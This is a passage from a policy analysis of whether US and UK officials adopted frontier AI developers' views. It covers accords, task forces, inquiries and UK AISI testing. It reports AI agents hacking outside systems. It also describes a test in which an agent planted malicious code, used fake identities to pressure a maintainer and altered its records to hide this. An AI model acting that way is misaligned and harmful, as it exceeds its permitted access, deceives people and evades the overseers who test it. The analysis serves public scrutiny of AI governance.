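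On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. The text fills one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
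- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any faults
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee both

The external auditor and the board committee go further than the 2023 promises. But unlike Biden's order, the agreement does not require the companies to give the government their test results. Trump described the agreement as "morally" binding. In the text, the signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

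The Accord follows the company-testing view almost entirely. Many of the companies already had internal safety teams. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They promised only to "aim" for the board committees to hold a first meeting by the same January date. The companies will write the standards, choose the auditor and decide who sits on the committees.

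Smaller companies had less of a say. In early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the voluntary testing framework that it kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected. Rules that only the largest firms have read and helped to shape could easily favour them. Baxter's definition of capture, which emphasises excluded groups, fits this episode better than most.

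### A task force, an investigation and a senator

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days, recommend how to oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael of the defence department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The Force has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let the industry's leaders set up their own body to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

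Yet the Force's leaders have been blunt with the companies. In their first message, they warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, and Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help repair the systems. He called the government "the cop on the beat" and said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) adds that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. But the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and by early December its only concrete result was the list of dates the companies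 had accepted.

At that first meeting the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". Officials had paid less attention to loss of control in the 2025 plan. There they named cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones as the national security risks of frontier models, and treated control mainly as a subject for research. Officials took up the subject after models had broken into other organisations' computers, which could explain their interest even if no developer persuaded them.

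The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so it predates the Accord. The FTC can demand documents, and its investigations can end in civil penalties. It had not said whether it had found any violations. Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors, but he and Trump have promised to enforce existing law strictly, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

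The FTC was therefore helping the developers against the states in the same summer that it was investigating those developers. The belief that existing federal law is enough, without new rules, can explain both actions. An official can believe this without sharing the industry's interests, though her decisions will often please the industry.

The Justice Department's position is more ambiguous. Its own task force, announced on 5 November, is mainly supposed to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that federal prosecutors should, on request, notify the task force before they seek charges in AI cases. The task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These arrangements could simply prevent offices from duplicating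 work, but they also give a few political appointees an early view of any case against a developer.

In Congress, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. He sent Altman a letter with 16 questions and called it "reckless" to have continued testing after the agents began to misbehave. He claimed that OpenAI had known about the behaviour and let the evaluations continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that METR's researchers, whose report he cited, had not determined when OpenAI became aware of it. He had better grounds for objecting that METR's researchers could not query the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity.

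Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls the inquiry "a mild concession" to public anger. It notes that most bills to regulate AI never reached a committee vote, and that OpenAI had given House members only some of the logs they requested, a week late. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source. But a letter puts little pressure on a company unless Congress follows it with a subpoena or a law.

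### The questions put to the president

By the end of 2026 the administration had still written no binding rule on frontier models. People well outside the industry disputed its belief that self-policing is enough, and that belief saved every developer money. These facts alone would support a charge of capture, but the answers to the other three questions are hard to reconcile with it.

Capture by contact requires an official to move towards what the industry tells him. Amodei and Altman, the two executives with the most to gain from Trump's trust, were telling the public that AI was dangerous, while Trump was calling such warnings a hoax. On the standard of proof, he gave little weight to developers' warnings about their own products and did not change his view after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations. Ferguson's worry about a moat reflects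 the same distrust but is more thoughtful. The FTC's investigation could lead to a costly decision but had not by December.

One reply from defenders of the capture theory is that officials may have absorbed the industry's views of 2024 and 2025 and kept them after the leading companies changed their positions. Kwak would expect this of people who adopt beliefs because high-status people hold them. But Sacks, Vance and Trump had expressed such views before or soon after they took office, so they had little time to absorb them there.

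The administration may instead have sided with the part of the industry that still wanted no rules. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, the trade associations kept fighting state laws, and Kupor's former firm has campaigned against AI regulation since 2023. This explanation fits the facts better, but it also narrows the claim, because "the developers' view" then means the view of some investors, a chip supplier and one or two developers.

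The remaining objection is that OpenAI did not mean what it said. Three weeks after asking for mandatory rules, it signed a voluntary agreement that put off legislation. A company that expected the president to refuse could ask for rules and get credit for asking. One good test would be what OpenAI's lobbyists told members of Congress about the FRONTIER Act. The bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cover developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. As introduced in July, it would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A developer that supported the bill before this change and opposed it afterwards would probably have wanted relief from state rules more than it wanted federal ones.

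### Ideology, money, votes and China

Ideology explains most of the 2025 policy. The people who wrote it had already said publicly that they distrusted regulation, and they served a president who had campaigned on repeal. Ideology also explains policies the developers did not want, such as the rule on ideological bias. It is a weaker explanation for the trade in chips. It is also a weaker explanation for the attack on state laws, because conservatives usually defend the states against the federal government.

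Large donations support the donor explanation. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz also helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an openly hostile article, reports that big technology companies gave money for Trump's new White House ballroom. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, one expert said many elected officials had taken a similar announcement from Andreessen Horowitz in 2023 as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

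Money does not seem to have decided policy, though. OpenAI had neither copyright protection nor a federal law overriding the states, and the FTC was investigating it. Donations may have bought access and probably discouraged some legislators from proposing rules, but they do not explain why the administration refused requests from companies whose leaders had donated so much.

Electoral politics explains the timing in 2026. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite heavy industry lobbying. Trump dismissed the dangers of AI in September 2026, then signed the Accord and created the Force within about a month, shortly before the congressional elections on 3 November. A president who believed the warnings were a hoax had little other reason to appoint a "cop on the beat". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation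 In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Many of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than loss of control, so the poll does not show support for any particular safety rule.

The Democrats won both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. Developers have not captured Congress as a whole, since they lost the vote on state laws by 99 to 1 and members of both parties are now sponsoring compulsory rules for frontier developers.

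The concern about rivalry with China has the most serious intellectual support. National security officials began restricting chip sales in October 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, so their concern did not come from the current lobbying. But the industry also helped shape this view. Schmidt's commission warned in 2021 that America might lose its lead, and according to one of Wei and colleagues' experts, companies have since regularly told policymakers that regulation would hand victory to China.

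The administration has not consistently acted on the rivalry with China. Officials who mainly feared Chinese AI would probably not have let China buy better chips, and many people who hold that fear opposed the sales. The contradiction became more visible in November 2026, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a scandal that renewed questions about its chips reaching China. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly, and members of both parties responded by pushing for stricter export controls.

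Among federal decisions since 2023, the chip sales are the best candidate for industry influence over what officials decided, because officials reversed themselves after hearing from the company that gained. The best candidate for influence by developers is narrower. The Biden and Trump administrations, which agreed on little else about AI, both began by accepting voluntary promises that the companies had helped to shape. Three months after the first promises, Biden's officials added a legal duty to report. By December 2026, Trump's officials had considered such a duty but had not imposed one.

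## Have UK policymakers taken over the developers' view of AI?

British ministers have changed their emphasis on AI more often than American ones. In March 2023 they promised light regulation, and by November they were hosting an international summit on catastrophic risk. In January 2025 a new government put growth first, and in November 2026 the prime minister told MPs that AI might outrun human control. Each position had the support of some developers at the time, so critics could allege capture at every stage.

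### How extreme risk reached Downing Street

In the white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and no new legal duties. It mentioned existential risk only briefly, as an unlikely danger that officials should monitor. The emphasis then shifted quickly:

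| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper |
| 24 April | Ministers announce £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers |
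| 24 May | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Scientists and executives sign the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes UK AISI |

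The meeting of 24 May is possible evidence of capture, but its timing cannot show that it changed Sunak's mind. Afterwards, Sunak and the three executives issued a joint statement that listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, and two weeks later he announced the summit. But the open letters and Hinton's departure fell within the same ten weeks as the meeting, and they too could have influenced him. The government had also said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, that it took seriously the long-term risk from general AI with the wrong goals.

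Hogarth was an investor with stakes in many AI companies, so he belonged to the industry's social world. Two months before his appointment, he had written an essay in the Financial Times calling on governments to slow the companies' race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio, an academic who later led the international scientific report that came out of the summit. Officials therefore heard the case for extreme risk from people who did not work for developers, some of whom wanted to restrain the companies.

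The government's response to the risk is more revealing. In October 2023 Sunak said developers should not mark their own homework, but also that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers had instead encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The government also kept the white paper's approach, confirming in 2024 that it would retain the five principles, according to *Governance of AI*, a report by MPs.

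Independent scientists who shared the fear of catastrophe wanted more than this. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) describes a paper in which 25 academic experts, including Hinton, asked governments to require rigorous risk assessments "with enforceable consequences" and to make developers show that their systems were safe. British ministers accepted much of the scientists' account of the danger but not the rules they proposed, which would have burdened developers most. This fits the loop of voluntary promises and immature tests that Yew and Judge describe.

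Ministers may also have chosen a testing body over legislation for the practical reason that they could set one up at once, while legislation takes years. They were not simply following Sam Altman either, since he had publicly asked for licences that May.

### The Lords committee's warning

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, complained to Sunak that it was a closed event that neglected people AI was already affecting. Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies competed to dominate a market worth billions of pounds, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

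The Lords committee wanted DSIT and the regulators to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Inadvertent capture would not count as capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, but the phrase describes cultural capture well. The committee also worried that the public would lose confidence if people from the private sector took powerful government posts without clear rules on conflicts of interest.

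The peers thought officials had already been listening too much to one group. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that they accused the government of a narrow view of AI safety and called its "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated. They considered cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material more pressing. *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024) discusses these criticisms alongside the white paper and lists support for innovation among the committee's priorities.

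The committee had no commercial stake in the argument, so its warning is more credible than most accusations from the industry. But it warned of a risk without showing that any official had given way. The government had not yet written any rules that could shut out smaller companies, so if developers had gained anything from the focus on catastrophe, it was mostly officials' attention. The committee's remedy, more emphasis on opportunities, also suited the companies.

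In May 2024 the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, told the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, that the government had done too little to protect key public bodies from capture, Computer Weekly reported.

Four of the five diagnostic questions have fairly clear answers for the Sunak government. Experts outside the industry disputed its belief that AI posed extreme risks, ministers had close contact with developers, voluntary promises suited the companies, and ministers made no decision that hurt a developer much. The Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers, looked into the same three partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as the FTC. It closed all three inquiries after deciding that it could not investigate the deals as mergers.

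The evidence suggests that UK policymakers did not adopt the developers' view on the standard of proof. Officials spent £100 million on checking developers' claims, which they would have had little reason to do if they simply trusted them. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the checks had gaps because some companies did not let the new institute test their models before release. But the MPs whose report he describes responded by asking the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

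### Growth first

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By January 2025 ministers were talking mainly about growth. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described a new "blueprint to accelerate growth" in a letter to a committee chair, and enclosed the scientific report on AI safety that Bengio had led (Kyle (2025)).

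The blueprint was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. Ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations, which included more public computing power, special zones for data centres and wider use of AI in government. Clifford also advised them to keep supporting UK AISI. His career is a good example of the closeness that worried the Lords committee, but also of how one adviser could support both safety testing and rapid growth.

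Ministers promoted the plan with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. Quoting the top of a range could reflect a low standard of proof for the industry's promises, but it is weak evidence that ministers had absorbed the developers' outlook, because optimism about growth was also common among people who wanted strict rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which MPs criticised the lack of safety law, cited an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points and used the upper end to estimate that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

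### New names and new partners

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has called this "a clearer, more focused remit". Critics of the developers cared about bias, so the change suited the companies. It also suited the Trump administration, which disliked government work on bias. Three days before the renaming, its vice president had attacked excessive AI regulation while in Paris.

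The institute kept working on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian government's institute and several charities among the backers. The institute has a conflict of interest because it raises research money with a company whose models it tests, but a captured official would have reason to avoid this subject.

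On the day of the renaming, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which agreed to explore how Claude models could improve public services. OpenAI signed one in July 2025 that covered possible investment in data centres, use of its models in government, and technical exchanges with UK AISI. Google DeepMind followed in December with plans for an automated laboratory and early access to its scientific tools for British researchers. None of the memoranda is legally binding. Under them, the same company could be an investor, a government supplier and a developer whose models the government tests, so officials might worry that a dispute over one role would harm the relationship in the other two.

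The government publishes records of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter. The Guardian reviewed two years of these records, up to October 2025, and counted more than 600 meetings with technology companies and their lobbyists, and fewer than 100 with groups campaigning on child safety and copyright. The imbalance resembles the one Kwak found at the American derivatives regulator and is good evidence of unequal access. But "technology companies" covers far more than frontier developers, and ministers have many reasons to meet them, including online safety and data centres. The records also describe the purpose of each meeting in only a few words, so they cannot show that anyone changed a minister's mind.

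People also moved between government and the companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes Jade Leung as both the prime minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer. She previously worked at OpenAI. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI two months later. In January 2025 ministers appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. This may have been the clearest signal to officials that the government wanted a friendlier approach to large technology companies. Yet under Gurr the authority gave Google a special legal status in internet search that lets the authority impose rules on the company.

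### The bill that never came

The new government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports said the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and put UK AISI at arm's length from ministers. A draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) noted that 20 months after the announcement there was still "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

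Labour's failure to introduce an AI bill, which broke a manifesto promise, is the strongest evidence for capture in the British record. Trump, by contrast, had promised voters deregulation. A manifesto is not legally binding, but it gives critics a measure of the public interest that the government itself chose.

The evidence on why the bill disappeared is less clear. If the reports were right, it would mostly have required developers to do what they had already promised, so they had little reason to fight it. Some might have welcomed it, since complying would have been cheaper for them than for a newcomer. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The LabourList article, which argues for much tougher regulation, blames "competing priorities". Either explanation could be true without any official having adopted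 the industry's beliefs.

Some independent regulators also thought new powers were not the main need. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the law on AI-related discrimination was largely in place, but that they lacked money and staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said amounted to a 35 per cent cut. These regulators had no reason to please developers. However, they were talking mainly about how people use AI, and they had no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

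The Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded by the developers' view. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten evidence sessions, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee found that the law left "far too much freedom" for powerful developers to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It also wanted to prohibit certain uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with the details to be decided after a public consultation (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had also introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, though such bills rarely become law (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play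 Catch Up*).

In October 2026 the business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but MPs found that each company used its own safety thresholds and judged whether its own models met them. In November the committee asked for a bill in the next session and a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could pause training or block a release (Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

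Both committees were cross-party and heard developers' arguments without adopting them. The companies had not captured Parliament's scrutiny of AI, whether or not they had captured ministers.

### Findings that developers would not have chosen

Any cultural capture in the British government would probably appear first at UK AISI, whose testers work most closely with developers. The institute's publications are therefore a good place to look for it.

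The institute had been testing frontier models for two years when it published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly, it reported finding a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the protections varied greatly. It also reported good news for the companies, as its staff now needed several hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general.

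A much more awkward report followed in August 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which it asked AI agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving one of the systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations:

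| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the table does not give a reliable rate for either model.

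The institute took part of the blame. It had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet, had no monitoring designed for the test, and in some runs had set up the task so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. In its response, OpenAI pointed to the missing instruction. But the institute also reported that some agents had behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, and it named the models and their makers. An evaluator that wanted to protect the companies could have left this out.

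The August report was not entirely unwelcome to the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. The AI Security Institute's (2026) next result, published on 28 September, was more damaging to OpenAI. In simulations, the company's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the figures as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters switched off. The institute's result was one of the least flattering it had published about a named model, and it concerned Leung's former employer.

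Publication came 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, and the institute had no power to delay the release. These reports are good evidence of the staff's beliefs, but they do not show that the institute's independence affected what OpenAI sold.

The institute was slower to respond to Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unanswered for almost two months (Byrne (2026)). The institute was handling a serious incident for much of that time, so the delay may not mean much. But if it meets developers constantly and its critics in Parliament rarely, it will hear more of the developers' view.

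Relations with the companies were also less comfortable than the memoranda suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld new models from the institute in September, but testing of frontier models had resumed by mid-October. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* attributes the interruption to the Trump administration, which had blocked access for testers outside the United States. If so, the episode is much better evidence of Britain's dependence on Washington than of whether Anthropic found British testers too strict.

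### What happened to the copyright plan

The copyright dispute came closest to a direct contest between AI developers and another British industry. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, to let companies train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Clifford had recommended loosening the rules. OpenAI wanted a broader exception that avoided the difficulties of an opt-out.

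Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the plan. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of silent recordings in protest. The House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used, but the Commons removed the amendments each time, and the bill became law in June 2025 without them. The government later reported that only 3 per cent of those who answered its consultation through the online survey supported its preferred option, while 88 per cent wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases.

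By March 2026 ministers had abandoned their preference. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, the committee's new chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the change but objected that ministers were offering only "best practice" on transparency, when she wanted a legal duty.

Officials who had fully absorbed the developers' view would probably have kept the plan, or at least defended it for longer. Ministers retreated because another industry had famous supporters, money and allies in Parliament. This fits Kwak's point that technology companies, unlike the mortgage lenders of the 2000s, often face powerful opponents. It also suggests that a lack of such opponents may explain the rest of the record. That is less reassuring, since no comparable industry stands to lose money from weak rules on loss of control.

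Developers still had no duty to disclose their training data, and a company that trains its models abroad has less to fear from British copyright law. The retreat denied developers a benefit but placed no new burden on them, so it only partly answers the fifth diagnostic question.

### Where did Burnham get his warning?

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a G20 agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on four principles: humans keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits.

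Two days before his warning, Burnham had spoken to the developers Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and asked them what governments should be doing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The same month, Amodei had published an essay proposing risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham's call for independent checks matches Amodei's. But Burnham did not propose to slow development, and anyone who had followed the British committees that autumn could have suggested outside checks and incident reporting.

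Burnham also relied on a letter in which UK AISI said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The prime minister had therefore received an official judgment that reflected badly on every developer's safety work.

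Part of the letter, though, concerned how far companies were using AI to build their next models, which outsiders cannot measure. The prime minister may thus have received some of the companies' information twice, once from Amodei and Hassabis and once through his officials. The institute's wider concern about control had a firmer basis than its view of how fast AI research was being automated, because it had seen an agent deceive real people in its own tests.

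The warning put Burnham closer to Amodei than to Trump, who had rejected calls for guardrails. That is weak evidence of capture, because the British institute could draw on the summer's incidents and reached a view that many independent scientists share. The evidence would be stronger if Burnham had accepted a remedy that only developers favoured. Instead, his principles would, if made law, require companies to report incidents and accept outside checks.

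### Belief or investment?

Conservative and Labour ministers wanted American technology companies to build data centres, hire staff and do research in Britain. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American companies announced investments worth £31 billion, mostly from Microsoft. A government that hopes for more such investment has a reason to avoid rules that competing countries do not impose, whatever its officials believe about AI.

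This motive explains the memoranda, the choice of Clifford, the reluctance to legislate, and why ministers did not follow OpenAI and Amodei when both called for more restraint in September 2026. If British officials had simply adopted the developers' beliefs, they might have revived the old bill. Instead, they offered only the possibility of legislation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in August that Britain could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing failed, while the government's growth strategy stayed the same (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

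The desire for investment explains some other decisions poorly. A government concerned only with pleasing developers would not have let its testers publish the Astra result, or committed new money in the 2026 Budget to testing frontier models. Britain may hope to profit from testing, and the business committee described AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, as a potential export industry. But almost any policy can serve somebody's idea of growth, so explaining the testing this way stretches the theory. Concern for national security explains the testing more simply, and fear of offending Washington may explain the missing bill just as well as the desire for investment does.

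The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Kwak's account of cognitive dissonance suggests that a minister who needs the companies' money will find it comfortable to believe that strict rules are unnecessary. People outside government cannot easily tell whether a minister believes this or is making a calculation. The difference matters because evidence of danger should sway a minister who is weighing costs and benefits, but may not sway one who has come to see the companies' interests as the country's.

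The incidents of 2026 provided that evidence, and ministers moved part of the way. In October Narayan had raised the possibility of using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that any duty might fall on hospitals and power companies, as victims, rather than on developers. When Downing Street described the bill again on 1 December, it announced only one new amendment, a commitment to review whether the rules should cover the government's own services.

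## What can be done about it, and what has worked?

A duty to report AI incidents would give officials more information, but officials who trust a developer too much may accept its account of each incident. After 2008, finance scholars proposed ways to correct this excessive trust. Few people have tested these proposals, and one of the best experiments involved Indian factories.

### Remedies proposed after 2008

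Kwak thinks cultural capture is an unavoidable by-product of people working together, so he looks for ways to reduce it. One is to lengthen the cooling-off period, during which former officials may not lobby their old agency. These bans are usually meant to stop officials from trading favours for jobs, but Kwak thinks they could also weaken the sense of shared identity between officials and lobbyists who used to be their colleagues. They would do little about friendships, which people can keep up without lobbying. Kwak also says that prosecuting bankers, where the facts justified it, might have reduced the prestige of finance.

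Some remedies give the industry's critics more access. Under the US Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can invite competing groups to negotiate a proposed rule with it. Officials then hear the industry's claims in front of people who will dispute them, which counteracts the effect of private relationships between officials and the industry. But taking part requires staff and time, so critics who run out of money would drop out.

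In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version, which they called tripartism. As Baxter describes it, a group from outside the industry would see all the information the regulator has, join the negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. An official could then no longer end a case alone by going easy on a firm. The group could be captured too, so Kwak expects the idea to work best if several groups compete for the role. For frontier AI, a right to sue would achieve little where there is no binding rule to enforce. Developers would also have security reasons not to show their systems to a campaign group.

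Governments can also pay public advocates to do similar work. Some American states have advocates who represent consumers in insurance proceedings, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an investor advocate inside the Securities and Exchange Commission. An advocate can attend meetings month after month, as company lobbyists do. An AI advocate would have a harder time deciding whom to represent, because some people want new models quickly and others want them delayed.

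Outside review checks the evidence behind a decision. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs sets standards for the data and peer review that American agencies use. Kwak thinks it helps to have generalists check an agency's work, because their loyalties and acquaintances differ from those of its staff. Baxter describes a proposal for a "Sentinel", an expert body that could demand information about financial policy and report to Congress but could not make rules. Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's Financial Services Authority, objected that regulatory judgments are partly political and cannot be entrusted to disinterested "wise men". Like the proposed Sentinel, UK AISI has expertise, but it cannot demand information from developers.

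Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed official contrarians, whose job would be to argue against an agency's prevailing view. Kwak likes the idea because officials may not notice how identity or status has shaped their beliefs. He cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Doing so removed each side's bias in its own favour and made settlement easier. But the participants had to think of the objections themselves, whereas an agency can hear a contrarian's objections and ignore them. A contrarian would need at least the right to a written answer and protection from dismissal.

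### What bank supervisors tried

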